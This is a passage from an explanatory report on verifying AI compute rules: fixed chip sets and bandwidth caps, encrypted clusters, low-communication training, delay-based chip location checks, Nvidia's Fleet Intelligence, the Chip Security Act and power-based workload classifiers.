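His party will be able to advance the bill. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Congress has also been moving towards stricter chip controls. In December, its leaders cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). A licensing mandate would require more of manufacturers than that act does, and the industry's trade association had already called the act's tracking requirements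 "potentially infeasible".

The published accounts of Foster's plan don't specify who would sign the licences, how long each would last or what an owner must show to renew one. If a US agency were the only signer, a foreign buyer would have no protection against a politically motivated refusal. If licences never expired, a chip smuggled after its first check would keep working.

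## Fixed sets: limits on how many chips can work together

An authority can also restrict a chip by limiting which other chips it can work with. In a RAND working paper that Ansari summarises, Kulp and colleagues (2024) proposed grouping chips into fixed sets. Chips in a set can exchange data only slowly with chips outside it. The manufacturer builds this limit into the hardware, so the chips send no reports and nobody reads their workloads.

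In the running example, a set of 256 chips performs about 10^17 FLOP per second and would need about 31 years to reach 10^26. The same set could train a small model of 10^22 FLOP in just over a day without asking anyone. The protection depends on the size of the set and on how fast each chip runs:

| Chips in the set | Time to 10^26 FLOP at 4×10^14 per chip per second | Time at 10^15 per chip per second |
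|---|---|---|
| 72 | 110 years | 44 years |
| 256 | 31 years | 12 years |
| 1,024 | 7.7 years | 3.1 years |
| 4,096 | 1.9 years | 9 months |

However, a fixed set limits how fast a model can be trained, while the rule in the example limits the total computation. A set of 256 chips would need almost 19 years to train the developer's lawful model of 6×10^25 FLOP. A set big enough to finish it in one year would need about 4,750 chips, and could pass 10^26 FLOP after 20 months. Fixed sets therefore suit a treaty that halts large training runs, or exports to buyers who should not train large models. Other developers would need permits for larger clusters.

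### Why training needs fast links

Developers usually speed up training by running several copies of a model at once, each on different data. At every step, each copy works out how all its weights should change, and the copies must combine these changes before they continue. Copies that serve customers answer requests independently and have no such changes to combine.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference between training and serving traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. In training, one set of changes to the weights comes to 1.34 terabytes at two bytes per weight. If a step takes 10 seconds, each copy of the model must send 134 gigabytes per second and receive as much. A group of 72 chips serving the model handles perhaps 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per chip per second. At two bytes per token,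 that is 1.4 megabytes per second for the whole group, roughly 100,000 times less than in training.

Today's chips exchange data far faster than either cap in this section would allow. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, an H100 can exchange 450 GB/s with its neighbours over Nvidia's NVLink connections and 50 GB/s with the wider cluster over an InfiniBand network. Ansari reports a proposal to allow less than 1 GB/s outside an authorised group. The proposal began with a request for comment from the US export-control agency.

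Whoever writes such a rule must say whether the cap applies to each chip or to the whole set. If each of 256 chips may send 1 GB/s, together they can send DeepSeek-R1's 1.34 terabytes in about five seconds, and ordinary training across sets remains possible. If the whole set shares 1 GB/s, the same transfer takes 22 minutes.

No chip on the market enforces this kind of limit. Ansari considers limits inside the chip speculative, but thinks limits imposed by outside network equipment are achievable in the near term.

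### A set held together by encryption

A cap on a network cable fails if the owner can add another cable. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of a three-part study of flexHEG, describe a version in which extra cables would not help, because only listed chips can decrypt each other's traffic. The guarantee processor sealed in with each chip controls the data path in and out. The devices form a cluster as follows:

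1. The owner declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the devices that its chip will send to.
3. It obtains their public keys from a table stored locally, or asks an outside authority to approve the list and supply the keys. The authority can attach limits on speed or time.
4. It generates a random session key, which will encrypt everything its chip sends.
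5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read the sender's traffic.

To create fixed sets of 256 chips, the processors would have to reject any longer list and require all members of a set to have the same list. Overlapping lists would defeat the limit. If chip 256 belonged to one set with chips 1 to 255 and to another with chips 257 to 511, it could pass data between the two sets at full speed.

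The developer discloses nothing if step 3 uses a local table, but if it uses outside approval, the authority learns the layout of each cluster before the work begins. Petrie and Aarne think this could be useful transparency in an international agreement. They suggest that rival states could each monitor the manufacture of the devices and publish their own table of keys, so that anyone could compare the tables.

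Training often sends the same data to many chips, so for efficiency each sender uses one session key for all its recipients. An attacker who breaks into one device therefore gets the session keys of every device that sends to it, and can read their traffic or forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne propose having each device occasionally sign with its private key to expose forgeries. The signatures would not stop the compromised device from passing decrypted data to chips outside the set.

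Encryption also takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations per byte: 50 to encrypt the data and 25 to prove that nobody has altered it. An H100 can move 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, counting both directions, and perform 1.98×10^15 simple integer operations per second. The share needed to encrypt all NVLink traffic is therefore

(900×10^9 × 75) / (1.98×10^15) ≈ 3 per cent.

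Encrypting everything that passes between the chip and its memory, at about 3,000 gigabytes per second, would take about 11 per cent. A fixed set only needs to protect traffic between chips, so the lower figure applies. It equals the output of about 300 of the developer's 10,000 chips, although dedicated encryption circuits could do the work instead. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase of about 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation. They present all these figures as rough estimates. Encryption would also benefit the developer by stopping a spy from copying weights off the cables.

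### Training with little communication

In a method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each group of chips trains its own copy of a model for hundreds of steps, instead of one, before the groups average their changes. If this works well enough at scale, the developer could give each of its 39 sets a copy and train one model across nearly the whole fleet. With no loss of efficiency, the sets would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days, the same time it would take without the limit.

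Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a cap against DiLoCo on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Ordinary training of models with a few billion weights sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the machines. Serving text needed about 10 KB/s and generating images peaked at 700 KB/s, so they set an alarm at 1 MB/s. DiLoCo, averaging every 500 steps, cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but it still set off the alarm because the data travelled in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s.

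A cheat who knew about the alarm would spread the data out. The more useful question is whether an update can get through a hard cap before the next one is due. The following table gives the minimum time to send one update for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, both at two bytes per weight and compressed to half a byte:

| Cap for the whole set | Two bytes per weight | Half a byte per weight |
|---|---|---|
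| 1 GB/s | 22 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 125 MB/s | 3 hours | 45 minutes |
| 10 MB/s | 37 hours | 9 hours |
| 1 MB/s | 16 days | 4 days |

At 10 seconds per step, 500 steps take 83 minutes. A cap of 1 GB/s leaves plenty of time to send either kind of update, if the chips can keep training during the transfer. A cap of 125 MB/s leaves enough time for only the compressed one. At 10 MB/s, neither would arrive in time, so the developer would have to average much less often, which may make training less effective.

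The verifier can't set the cap arbitrarily low, because honest services need bandwidth too. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from Lucid Computing, which is developing such a system, allows 5 to 6 MB/s for text sent to a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips, including the overhead of web protocols. Requests full of images could need 30 to 60 MB/s. Compressed DiLoCo updates for the model above would need about 67 MB/s. The gap between serving and training, which is 100,000-fold for ordinary training, therefore shrinks with compressed DiLoCo to about twelvefold for text and almost disappears for images.

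Lucid Computing chooses a cap of 125 MB/s per rack. It also limits each rack's memory to what serving requires and uses a router to send incoming requests to racks at random, so that one rack cannot easily address another. For a model of 60 trillion weights, ten times its estimate of today's largest, it calculates that training would take at least 350 times as long, so a three-month run would last almost 90 years. But nobody has yet built or attacked the system, and an AI model generated the analysis behind the slowdown estimate.

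These obstacles would also do less to stop a smaller model. Training takes roughly 8 to 16 bytes of memory per weight by Lucid Computing's figures, so a model of 671 billion weights needs 5 to 11 terabytes, and a full copy fits in the rack's 13.5 terabytes. Random routing is also a weaker defence against DiLoCo, because every rack needs the same averaged update and it matters less which one receives a message. The example's limit of 10^26 FLOP would cover many models of this size, so the 350-fold penalty may not apply to them.

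Actual training runs over slow links have been much smaller. Ansari reported in April 2026 that start-ups were already training models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The figure comes from earlier work, so the record may now be higher. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes 6×10^22 FLOP, by the common rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token. A single set of 256 chips could do that in a week. Such a run shows that slow links can support training, but it is more than a thousand times too small to show that dozens of sets could reach 10^26 FLOP together. A run with ten times as many weights and ten times as much data would take one set almost two years, so cooperation between sets would start to matter.

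The proposed 1 GB/s is therefore too high, at eight times the speed of a fast (one gigabit per second) internet connection. For sets that serve text, a shared cap of around 10 MB/s is more defensible, and the authority would need to revise it as training methods improve. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include fixed sets in their plan for a global pause on large training runs, but they warn that the long-term usefulness of networking limits is "increasingly questionable" (quoted in Ansari).

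A low cap may also fail to prevent training that resembles serving. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, so most of the computing goes into producing text. Another method, LoRA, trains only a small fraction of the weights, so it has much smaller updates to send. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test either method.

### Costs to honest users

If the manufacturer permanently fixes which chips belong to a set, the owner can't replace failed chips with ones that work at full speed. If 5 per cent failed each year, a set of 256 would be down to about 198 after five years. The manufacturer could include spares, an option Petrie and Aarne consider for sealed enclosures that hold several chips. They note that spares work better where chips connect through a central hub than in a grid, where one failed chip disrupts the routes around it.

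With encrypted sets, the owner could list a replacement chip. But unlimited changes would let the owner get around the cap. Two sets could each train a copy of a model for an hour and then exchange half their members. Each new set would contain chips from both old sets, so it could average the two copies at full speed and continue training. The guarantee processors would have to restrict how often a chip changes sets, with exceptions for repairs. If an authority approved those exceptions, it would learn something about the developer's fleet.

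Permanent sets also complicate resale. Fifty chips bought from a set of 256 couldn't work at full speed with the buyer's other chips, so the seller might have to keep the set together. The same restriction would make chips separated from their set less valuable to smugglers.

Large services mostly fit within a set. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, operators spread one copy of a model over dozens of chips or the low hundreds. Loading the model is harder. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-R1 occupies 671 gigabytes and would take almost 19 hours to load at 10 MB/s. They suggest sending the weights through a server trusted by the verifier, which would check them first. Exempting incoming weights is safer than raising the cap in both directions, because sets that train together must also send updates out. A strict limit on outgoing data also helps the developer, because a thief would need nearly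 eight days to copy the model at 1 MB/s.

Fixed sets would hinder research most. Under Lucid Computing's design, a rack may only answer requests, so web searches and code execution have to happen elsewhere, and engineers can no longer freely debug or fine-tune models on it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that experiments take up a significant share of AI chips' time, but they did not test experiments or other uses such as weather simulation. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what speed would block the largest training runs while still permitting legitimate supercomputing.

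The developer could reduce the disruption by putting only its serving chips in fixed sets. Suppose it commits 6,000 chips to serving and leaves 4,000 unrestricted. If the sets cannot contribute to training, the unrestricted chips would need about two years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the verifier could accept the developer's claim for that long, instead of 290 days, without any evidence about workloads. Research would be slower, because the lawful model of 6×10^25 FLOP would take 14 months to train on 4,000 chips, compared with 174 days on the whole fleet.

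## Location checks: Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

No chip on sale today needs a permit to run or belongs to a fixed set, so a chip that disappears from its declared data centre works just as well for whoever receives it. Governments have therefore begun with the simpler problem of establishing where each chip is. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), tens of thousands of advanced chips evade US export controls every year. Smugglers usually use a shell company in Malaysia or another third country, as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shipment may hold anywhere from a handful of chips to 10,000, which is how many the developer in the running example owns.

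Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026).

### Measuring distance by delay

Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate a chip. The receiver needs a view of the sky, and an owner who controls the antenna can feed it a false signal. Most proposals instead time a message's round trip between the chip and a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place). The server sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce with its own key and sends it back. The server then stops the clock and checks the signature.

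A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond and has to travel both ways. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres therefore satisfies

d ≤ 200 × t / 2 = 100t.

A round trip of 10 ms puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. This assumes that the whole route is fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with a chain of radio towers could answer from half as far away again. A cautious verifier would use the higher speed:

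| Round trip | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away, and the mainland is slightly farther. A reply within 12 ms shows that the chip is in neither place, because even light could not make the round trip that quickly. A landmark in Hanoi would be much less useful, because the Chinese border is only about 130 km away and a reply would have to arrive in less than a millisecond to rule out China.

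The owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is but not nearer. Delaying or rerouting the reply adds time, and no signal can travel faster than light. The chip can't reply early because it can't predict the nonce, and a computer placed next to the landmark can't reply for the chip because it doesn't have the chip's key. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that an owner can route simple location pings through proxy networks. A proxy can fool a service that looks up an internet address, but it only delays a signed and timed reply, which makes the chip look more distant.

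A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little, because cables rarely run straight, routers add delay, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the estimate. The verifier can deal with congestion by asking many times and keeping the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough. It should be more careful about subtracting an allowance for signing, because if it subtracts 2 ms and the chip can sign in 1 ms, it will place the chip up to 100 km too near.

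Researchers have already demonstrated a rudimentary version on H100 chips, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (IAPS, September 2026).

All of this depends on the key staying inside the chip. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key. A smuggler could then load it onto an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would answer every ping while the chip ran in China. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by a hardware fingerprint instead of a key, and they re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips in small-scale tests. A working system would have to do this for millions of chips and stop owners from replaying measurements recorded before a chip was moved.

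### Keeping the address private

The test only sets a maximum distance, so the developer can delay its replies to avoid revealing more exactly where its chips are. Suppose its data centre is 50 km from the landmark and the rule demands a reply within 12 ms. A prompt reply might take 1 ms and would place the chips within 100 km or so. If the developer instead holds each reply until the round trip takes 11 ms, the verifier learns from the timing only that the chips are within 1,650 km, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light. That still excludes Hainan.

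A random delay would work less well, because a verifier could ask a hundred times and use the quickest reply to get close to the true distance. The developer should aim for the same total response time on every request, and from every landmark if there are several. Its internet address may still reveal the city, and a large data centre is hard to hide from satellites. The method suits a developer that wants to avoid confirming which of several known buildings holds which chips.

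With padded replies, the verifier receives each chip's identity, confirmation that it was switched on and connected at a certain time, and a yes or no on its location. The verifier could learn a little from the pattern of connections, for instance that 2,000 new chips began responding in March, but it learns nothing about what the chips were doing.

### Chips that do not answer

An owner can prevent the measurement by unplugging the network cable, though this does not necessarily get around the rule. The landmark cannot distinguish a disconnected smuggled chip from one that is broken, switched off or still in its box. IAPS acknowledges that delay checks offer limited visibility during shipping and warehousing, before anyone installs the chips. This gap is serious because investigators have found that smuggling typically happens in transit, according to Transformer. The smugglers that Grunewald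 describes would never need to switch on a chip in the permitted country.

The authority can narrow the gap by keeping a registry of chips and setting deadlines for their replies. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study by Brass and Aarne, suggests combining delay checks with a central chip registry. If the registry records each sale, the authority can require a first reply within, say, 60 days of delivery and another every week after that, and investigate when a reply is missing. IAPS recommends starting with delay checks and using video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

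Suppose 9,700 of the developer's 10,000 chips respond in time and 300 do not. The developer says they are faulty or in storage. An inspector could ask to see 20 of the 300, picked at random by serial number. If half of the 300 had gone abroad, the chance that all 20 would be there is less than one in a million. If only 30 had gone, the inspector would still find all 20 about 11 per cent of the time and miss the diversion, so might reasonably ask to see more. The inspector can examine the chips in a storeroom, without entering the hall where the other chips are working.

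The missing chips matter more for export control than for the developer's claim about training, because 300 chips alone would need about 26 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The location check confirms the number of chips in the larger fleet, but not how much of their work went to each model.

Under offline licensing, the authority could require a valid location reply before issuing the next permit. Without that requirement, the only penalties are ordinary ones, such as fines and refusal of future sales, which have no effect on a shell company that has already dissolved.

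### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Governments could use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence for location checks, although Nvidia designed and marketed it to help data-centre operators find overheating, faulty or idle chips. Nvidia introduced the tool in December 2025 and made it generally available, free of charge, in May 2026.

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains Nvidia chips. In its launch post, Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it can report on the machine but not change its configuration. Nvidia has published the source code, so customers can see what the agent collects. The agent streams its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the operator views them on a dashboard.

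On its two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the service also checks attestations:

1. The agent asks the chip for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The chip signs them, using a certificate that traces back to Nvidia's root of trust.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service over an encrypted connection.
4. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware.
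5. It returns a pass or a fail, which appears on the dashboard.

The check runs daily or whenever the operator asks, and establishes that the chip is a genuine Nvidia product with unaltered firmware. For the H100, which belongs to the older Hopper generation, the service offers monitoring but no attestation. A developer with 10,000 H100s could therefore use Fleet Intelligence to monitor them, but not to prove their identity to Nvidia. The prototype location check did run on H100s, so this limit comes from the product rather than the chip.

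The README that Nvidia (2026) published in March with version 0.3.4 of the agent leaves open whether attestation works on machines already running in confidential-computing mode. The developers with the most to hide are the most likely to use that mode. If the agent can't attest such a machine, a developer would have to choose between hiding its work from the host and proving the identity of its chips.

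It is also unclear how the tool establishes location. An Nvidia official said in December 2025 that the software could estimate a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The May 2026 launch post doesn't describe this measurement. It describes "compute zones", groups of servers that the customer enrolled as being in the same place. If an auditor sees only the zone, they must rely on the customer's word for the location, because the accompanying attestation proves only the chip's identity. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not specified how audits will verify location.

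### What the telemetry gives away

Telemetry means readings that a machine sends automatically to a distant computer. Nvidia's descriptions of the tool and its README between them list a wide range of readings, most of which have nothing to do with location:

| Readings | Why an operator wants them | What a long record could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, clock speed, memory use and bandwidth | To find idle or slow chips | When runs start and stop; roughly how much computing they take |
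| Power draw, temperature, throttling | To stay within power limits and avoid damage | Busy and quiet periods, even without the utilisation figures |
| NVLink, InfiniBand and network activity | To find failing links | How many chips work together |
| The server's processor, memory and disk use | To find bottlenecks | When a run loads data or saves its weights |
| Drivers, Nvidia's CUDA software and containers | To keep versions consistent | Some of the developer's software tools |
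| Error codes and failing memory | To replace parts early | How often faults interrupt a run |

The developer's largest model took 6×10^25 FLOP to train. Utilisation data would show 10,000 chips running heavily for 174 days and then stopping. An analyst who guessed that each chip performed between 3×10^14 and 5×10^14 useful FLOP per second would estimate a total between 4.5×10^25 and 7.5×10^25 FLOP, which is within 25 per cent of the true figure. The analyst would also know the day training ended, and so roughly when to expect the model. It is harder to say whether such readings can show what kind of run it was, and whether a developer can disguise it.

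Location checks also produce much less data. A daily check on the fleet yields 10,000 results, whereas the agent would produce 72 million readings a day if it took five from each chip every minute.

Nvidia said in its first announcement of the service that the telemetry is "customer managed and customizable", and the README describes an offline mode in which the agent writes its readings to files on the operator's own disk. An operator might therefore be able to keep the operational data on its own systems and send only what proves identity and location, which would disclose little more than a location check alone. But the secrets may belong to an AI developer that rents the chips from a cloud company. The cloud company decides how to configure the agent, and the readings describe the developer's work. The cloud company already has much of this information, but Nvidia, which supplies most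 of the developer's competitors, would also get it through the agent.

Telemetry is also weak evidence against a dishonest operator. The agent runs on a server that the operator controls, and its code is public, so the operator could write a version that reports invented figures for power or utilisation. The launch post describes signatures only on the integrity measurements. A compliance scheme that relied on the other readings would reveal details about honest developers' work while doing little to constrain dishonest ones. A government enforcing a location rule would lose little by leaving the operational readings out.

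### Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud providers

At first, customers chose whether to install the tool. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in the region to enrol during 2026 if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. According to the same article, Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

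On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further and announced that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company will also check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia said the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is a modest number compared with the hundreds of thousands the company runs in its own cloud.

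Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that nobody outside Nvidia yet knows when the duty begins, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a provider that refuses. Which generations it covers matters a good deal because older chips cannot attest through the tool. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* likewise found no published enforcement procedure or penalty.

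Even a strict version of the requirement would affect only companies that want to keep dealing with Nvidia. These include a neocloud that quietly sells some of its racks, because the missing chips would stop reporting and the company could lose future orders. A shell company that buys once through a reseller has no such reason to cooperate. The requirement should therefore be most useful for helping legitimate providers clear themselves, which would shorten investigators' list of suspects.

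A verified location also does not identify the chip's user. Hoefer gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be running regional cloud services for a US company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The Commerce Department addressed this separately with rules on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026, and Nvidia said it would apply them worldwide. Those rules depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are, and a location check does not help with that.

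### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act would make location checking a condition of export rather than a matter of company policy. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group including Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a House version within a week. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that exporters equip controlled chips with "mechanisms that implement location verification, using techniques that are feasible and appropriate", as quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Exporters would also have to report violations to BIS, such as signs that someone had disabled the tracking.

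In a second phase, the Commerce and Defense Departments would study mechanisms beyond location checks, such as protection against tampering or "functionality throttling", which slows a chip down, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The government could require these mechanisms within two years if it judged them appropriate.

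Later drafts made clear that a chip need not report its own position. An amendment from July 2025, published by the House Rules Committee, accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures. Its examples include regular on-site audits, certification by a US-headquartered company that it still controls the chips, and ping-based checks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, also stresses that the bill prescribes no particular method. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an official cost estimate of that version, lists on-site audits, location trackers and "legal attestations" as possibilities. Legal attestations are signed statements by a person or company and do not involve the chip.

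These methods differ in what they establish and in how much the developer gives away. The table adds remote video inspection, which IAPS compares with the others:

| Method | What it establishes | Main weakness | What else it may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | The chips are in the building on the day of the visit | It needs many inspectors, and chips can move afterwards | The layout of the site and its other equipment |
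| Remote video | An auditor has seen the chips through a camera | The owner may stage the scene or generate it with AI | Much the same as a visit, in a recording that others can replay |
| Company certification | A US company vouches that it still controls the chips | It depends on the company's honesty and records | Very little |
| Delay check | The chip was within a given distance when it replied | Silence, or a stolen key | Chip identities and when they are online |

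Certification by an outside company would suit a developer that rents from a large American cloud. A developer in a country that the US government distrusts will probably face audits or delay checks, and delay checks reveal less than audits.

### The bill's progress

The Act has come closer to becoming law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. By early November 2026, the Senate's version included it along with two other measures on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House and its likely next speaker, said he would work to keep those provisions.

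On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the three bills to the final defence package. Eastland attributed this to people familiar with the negotiations, who also said the bills had changed very little. A measure can easily be dropped at this stage, as another chip bill was in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, which Congress has done every year for half a century.

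Eastland says the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. This is somewhat looser than Senator Elizabeth Warren's call for every exported chip to be "tagged". If the final law keeps both options, the department will decide through its regulations how many chips must respond to location checks.

### Whether it is feasible, and who pays

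Supporters argue that export controls do little if nobody can tell where the chips went. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, says that China is trying to obtain American chips illegally and still relies on them for its AI. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that he also pointed to federal charges in March 2026 against three people accused of conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called for the government to explore location verification.

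The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia, AMD and other chip companies, strongly opposes the bill. It has called location features untested and possibly infeasible. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* quotes its warning against legislating "complex, costly, and unproven security features". The "industry support" in that title refers to a letter from companies such as GeoComply, which sells location checking and so stands to gain from the bill.

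The objection that location checks are infeasible has weakened. Researchers have run the check on H100s, Nvidia says its own software can locate chips, and the company now requires foreign customers to use that software. Critics can still fairly call the system untested in the sense that nobody has shown how well it withstands a smuggler who extracts keys or removes chips before their first reply. Success with cooperative customers doesn't show this. A mandate might still be worthwhile because it could make smuggling slower and more expensive, even if a well-funded group could get round it.

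The cost estimates on both sides are incomplete. Brass and Aarne calculated that a software-only delay scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to cost BIS $12 million between 2026 and 2031, mostly for ten extra employees at an average of $240,000 a year. Neither figure includes what exporters and data centres would spend on installation, investigating false alarms or receiving inspectors. The Budget Office also found that the bill's direct mandates on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a large mandate, but it counted only duties on companies that do not need an export licence. The law on such estimates does not treat licence conditions as mandates, so the estimate excludes the main expense that the industry complains about.

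Huizenga's own amendment of June 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026) would have the Commerce Department analyse the cost of possible mechanisms and devise incentives for companies to adopt them. The cost analysis would be useful before choosing a mechanism. Hoefer expects law-abiding American firms to carry most of the burden while smugglers continue much as before. Hoefer is probably right that these firms would do most of the paperwork, but overlooks that smugglers currently benefit because nobody counts the chips.

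### The dispute over backdoors

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors, giving the United States hidden access to secure systems. Nvidia denies this. When it announced the monitoring software, it also said that its chips contain no hardware tracking technology, no backdoors and no kill switches that would let an outsider disable them.

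American critics make a similar complaint, comparing the Act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read private messages. The government abandoned the chip after a public outcry. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, replies that the Act explicitly forbids such backdoors and that confirming a location is different from decrypting messages.

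The supporters are right on the narrow technical point. Signing a nonce doesn't give the landmark server access to the chip's memory or a way to stop the chip. It shows the server that a certain key answered within a certain time. If the chip's software did nothing but check location, it would be less intrusive than the ordinary reports that many programs send to their makers.

Nvidia's denial may well be accurate, but a foreign buyer has no way to confirm that this is all the software does. Nvidia publishes the code of its monitoring agent, while the firmware beneath it and the design of the chip are closed. Requiring the agent also means that the data centre must connect regularly to an American company, which a security-minded operator might refuse even if the messages are harmless.

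The buyer may also reasonably worry about later laws. The Act as introduced raised the possibility of throttling, a mild form of remote control, and Foster's licensing plan would make a chip's operation depend on American permission. A government that accepts location checks this year therefore has some reason to expect to be asked for more. On this point, the industry's warning about lost trust is more persuasive than its doubts about the technology, though the warning also suits companies that want to sell more chips with fewer conditions.

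A treaty could address some of the worry about who runs the servers. Nvidia doesn't have to operate the landmark servers used in the delay method. The host country and the exporting country could run them together, verify each signature against certificates that Nvidia publishes, and report to the exporter only the serial numbers of chips that missed their deadline. The data centre could relay the messages through its own gateway, pad the replies and keep a copy of everything that left. Neither Nvidia nor the US government would then receive a stream of readings from foreign machines, though the buyer would still have to trust the chip.

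## Recognising forbidden workloads from power use and hardware counters

A location check doesn't show what the developer's 10,000 chips compute. Fixed sets could keep the 6,000 serving chips out of any large training run, but they restrict how the chips connect. A verifier could get the same assurance without that restriction if it could confirm from outside that those chips only serve customers.

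Researchers build classifiers, programs that sort recordings into categories, by running known workloads and recording measurements such as power draw. The classifier finds patterns in these labelled recordings that separate training from serving and from other computing. It can then label a new recording without access to code, data or weights.

### Why training leaves a different pattern

Training repeats a cycle of three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data and makes predictions. The backward pass calculates how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. The optimizer update then applies the changes. Serving consists of forward passes only.

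The optimizer update is the easiest phase to recognise. It mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the arithmetic circuits do less and power draw dips briefly at every training step. Memory use also distinguishes training, because training stores the weights, the changes to them and other intermediate values. Chips that train together exchange these changes at every step, which produces bursts of traffic. A count of clock cycles is less useful, because it measures how long a chip worked but doesn't identify the computation.

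Average power draw and counter readings are poor evidence of training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 35 per cent fell within training's range for the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic. The paper also argues that an evader cannot remove the energy difference, since training takes about three times as much energy per token as serving. That holds per token, but a verifier can't use it without knowing how many tokens the chip processed. A chip serving three times as many tokens would use about as much energy as one that trains. The part of the paper's classifier that separates training from serving uses changes over time instead of absolute levels of power and memory.

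### What the experiments found

Early classifiers used records from cooperative computing centres, whose users had no reason to hide anything. Ansari cites work on data from MIT's Supercloud system that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no systematic test against deliberate evasion and no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power draw.

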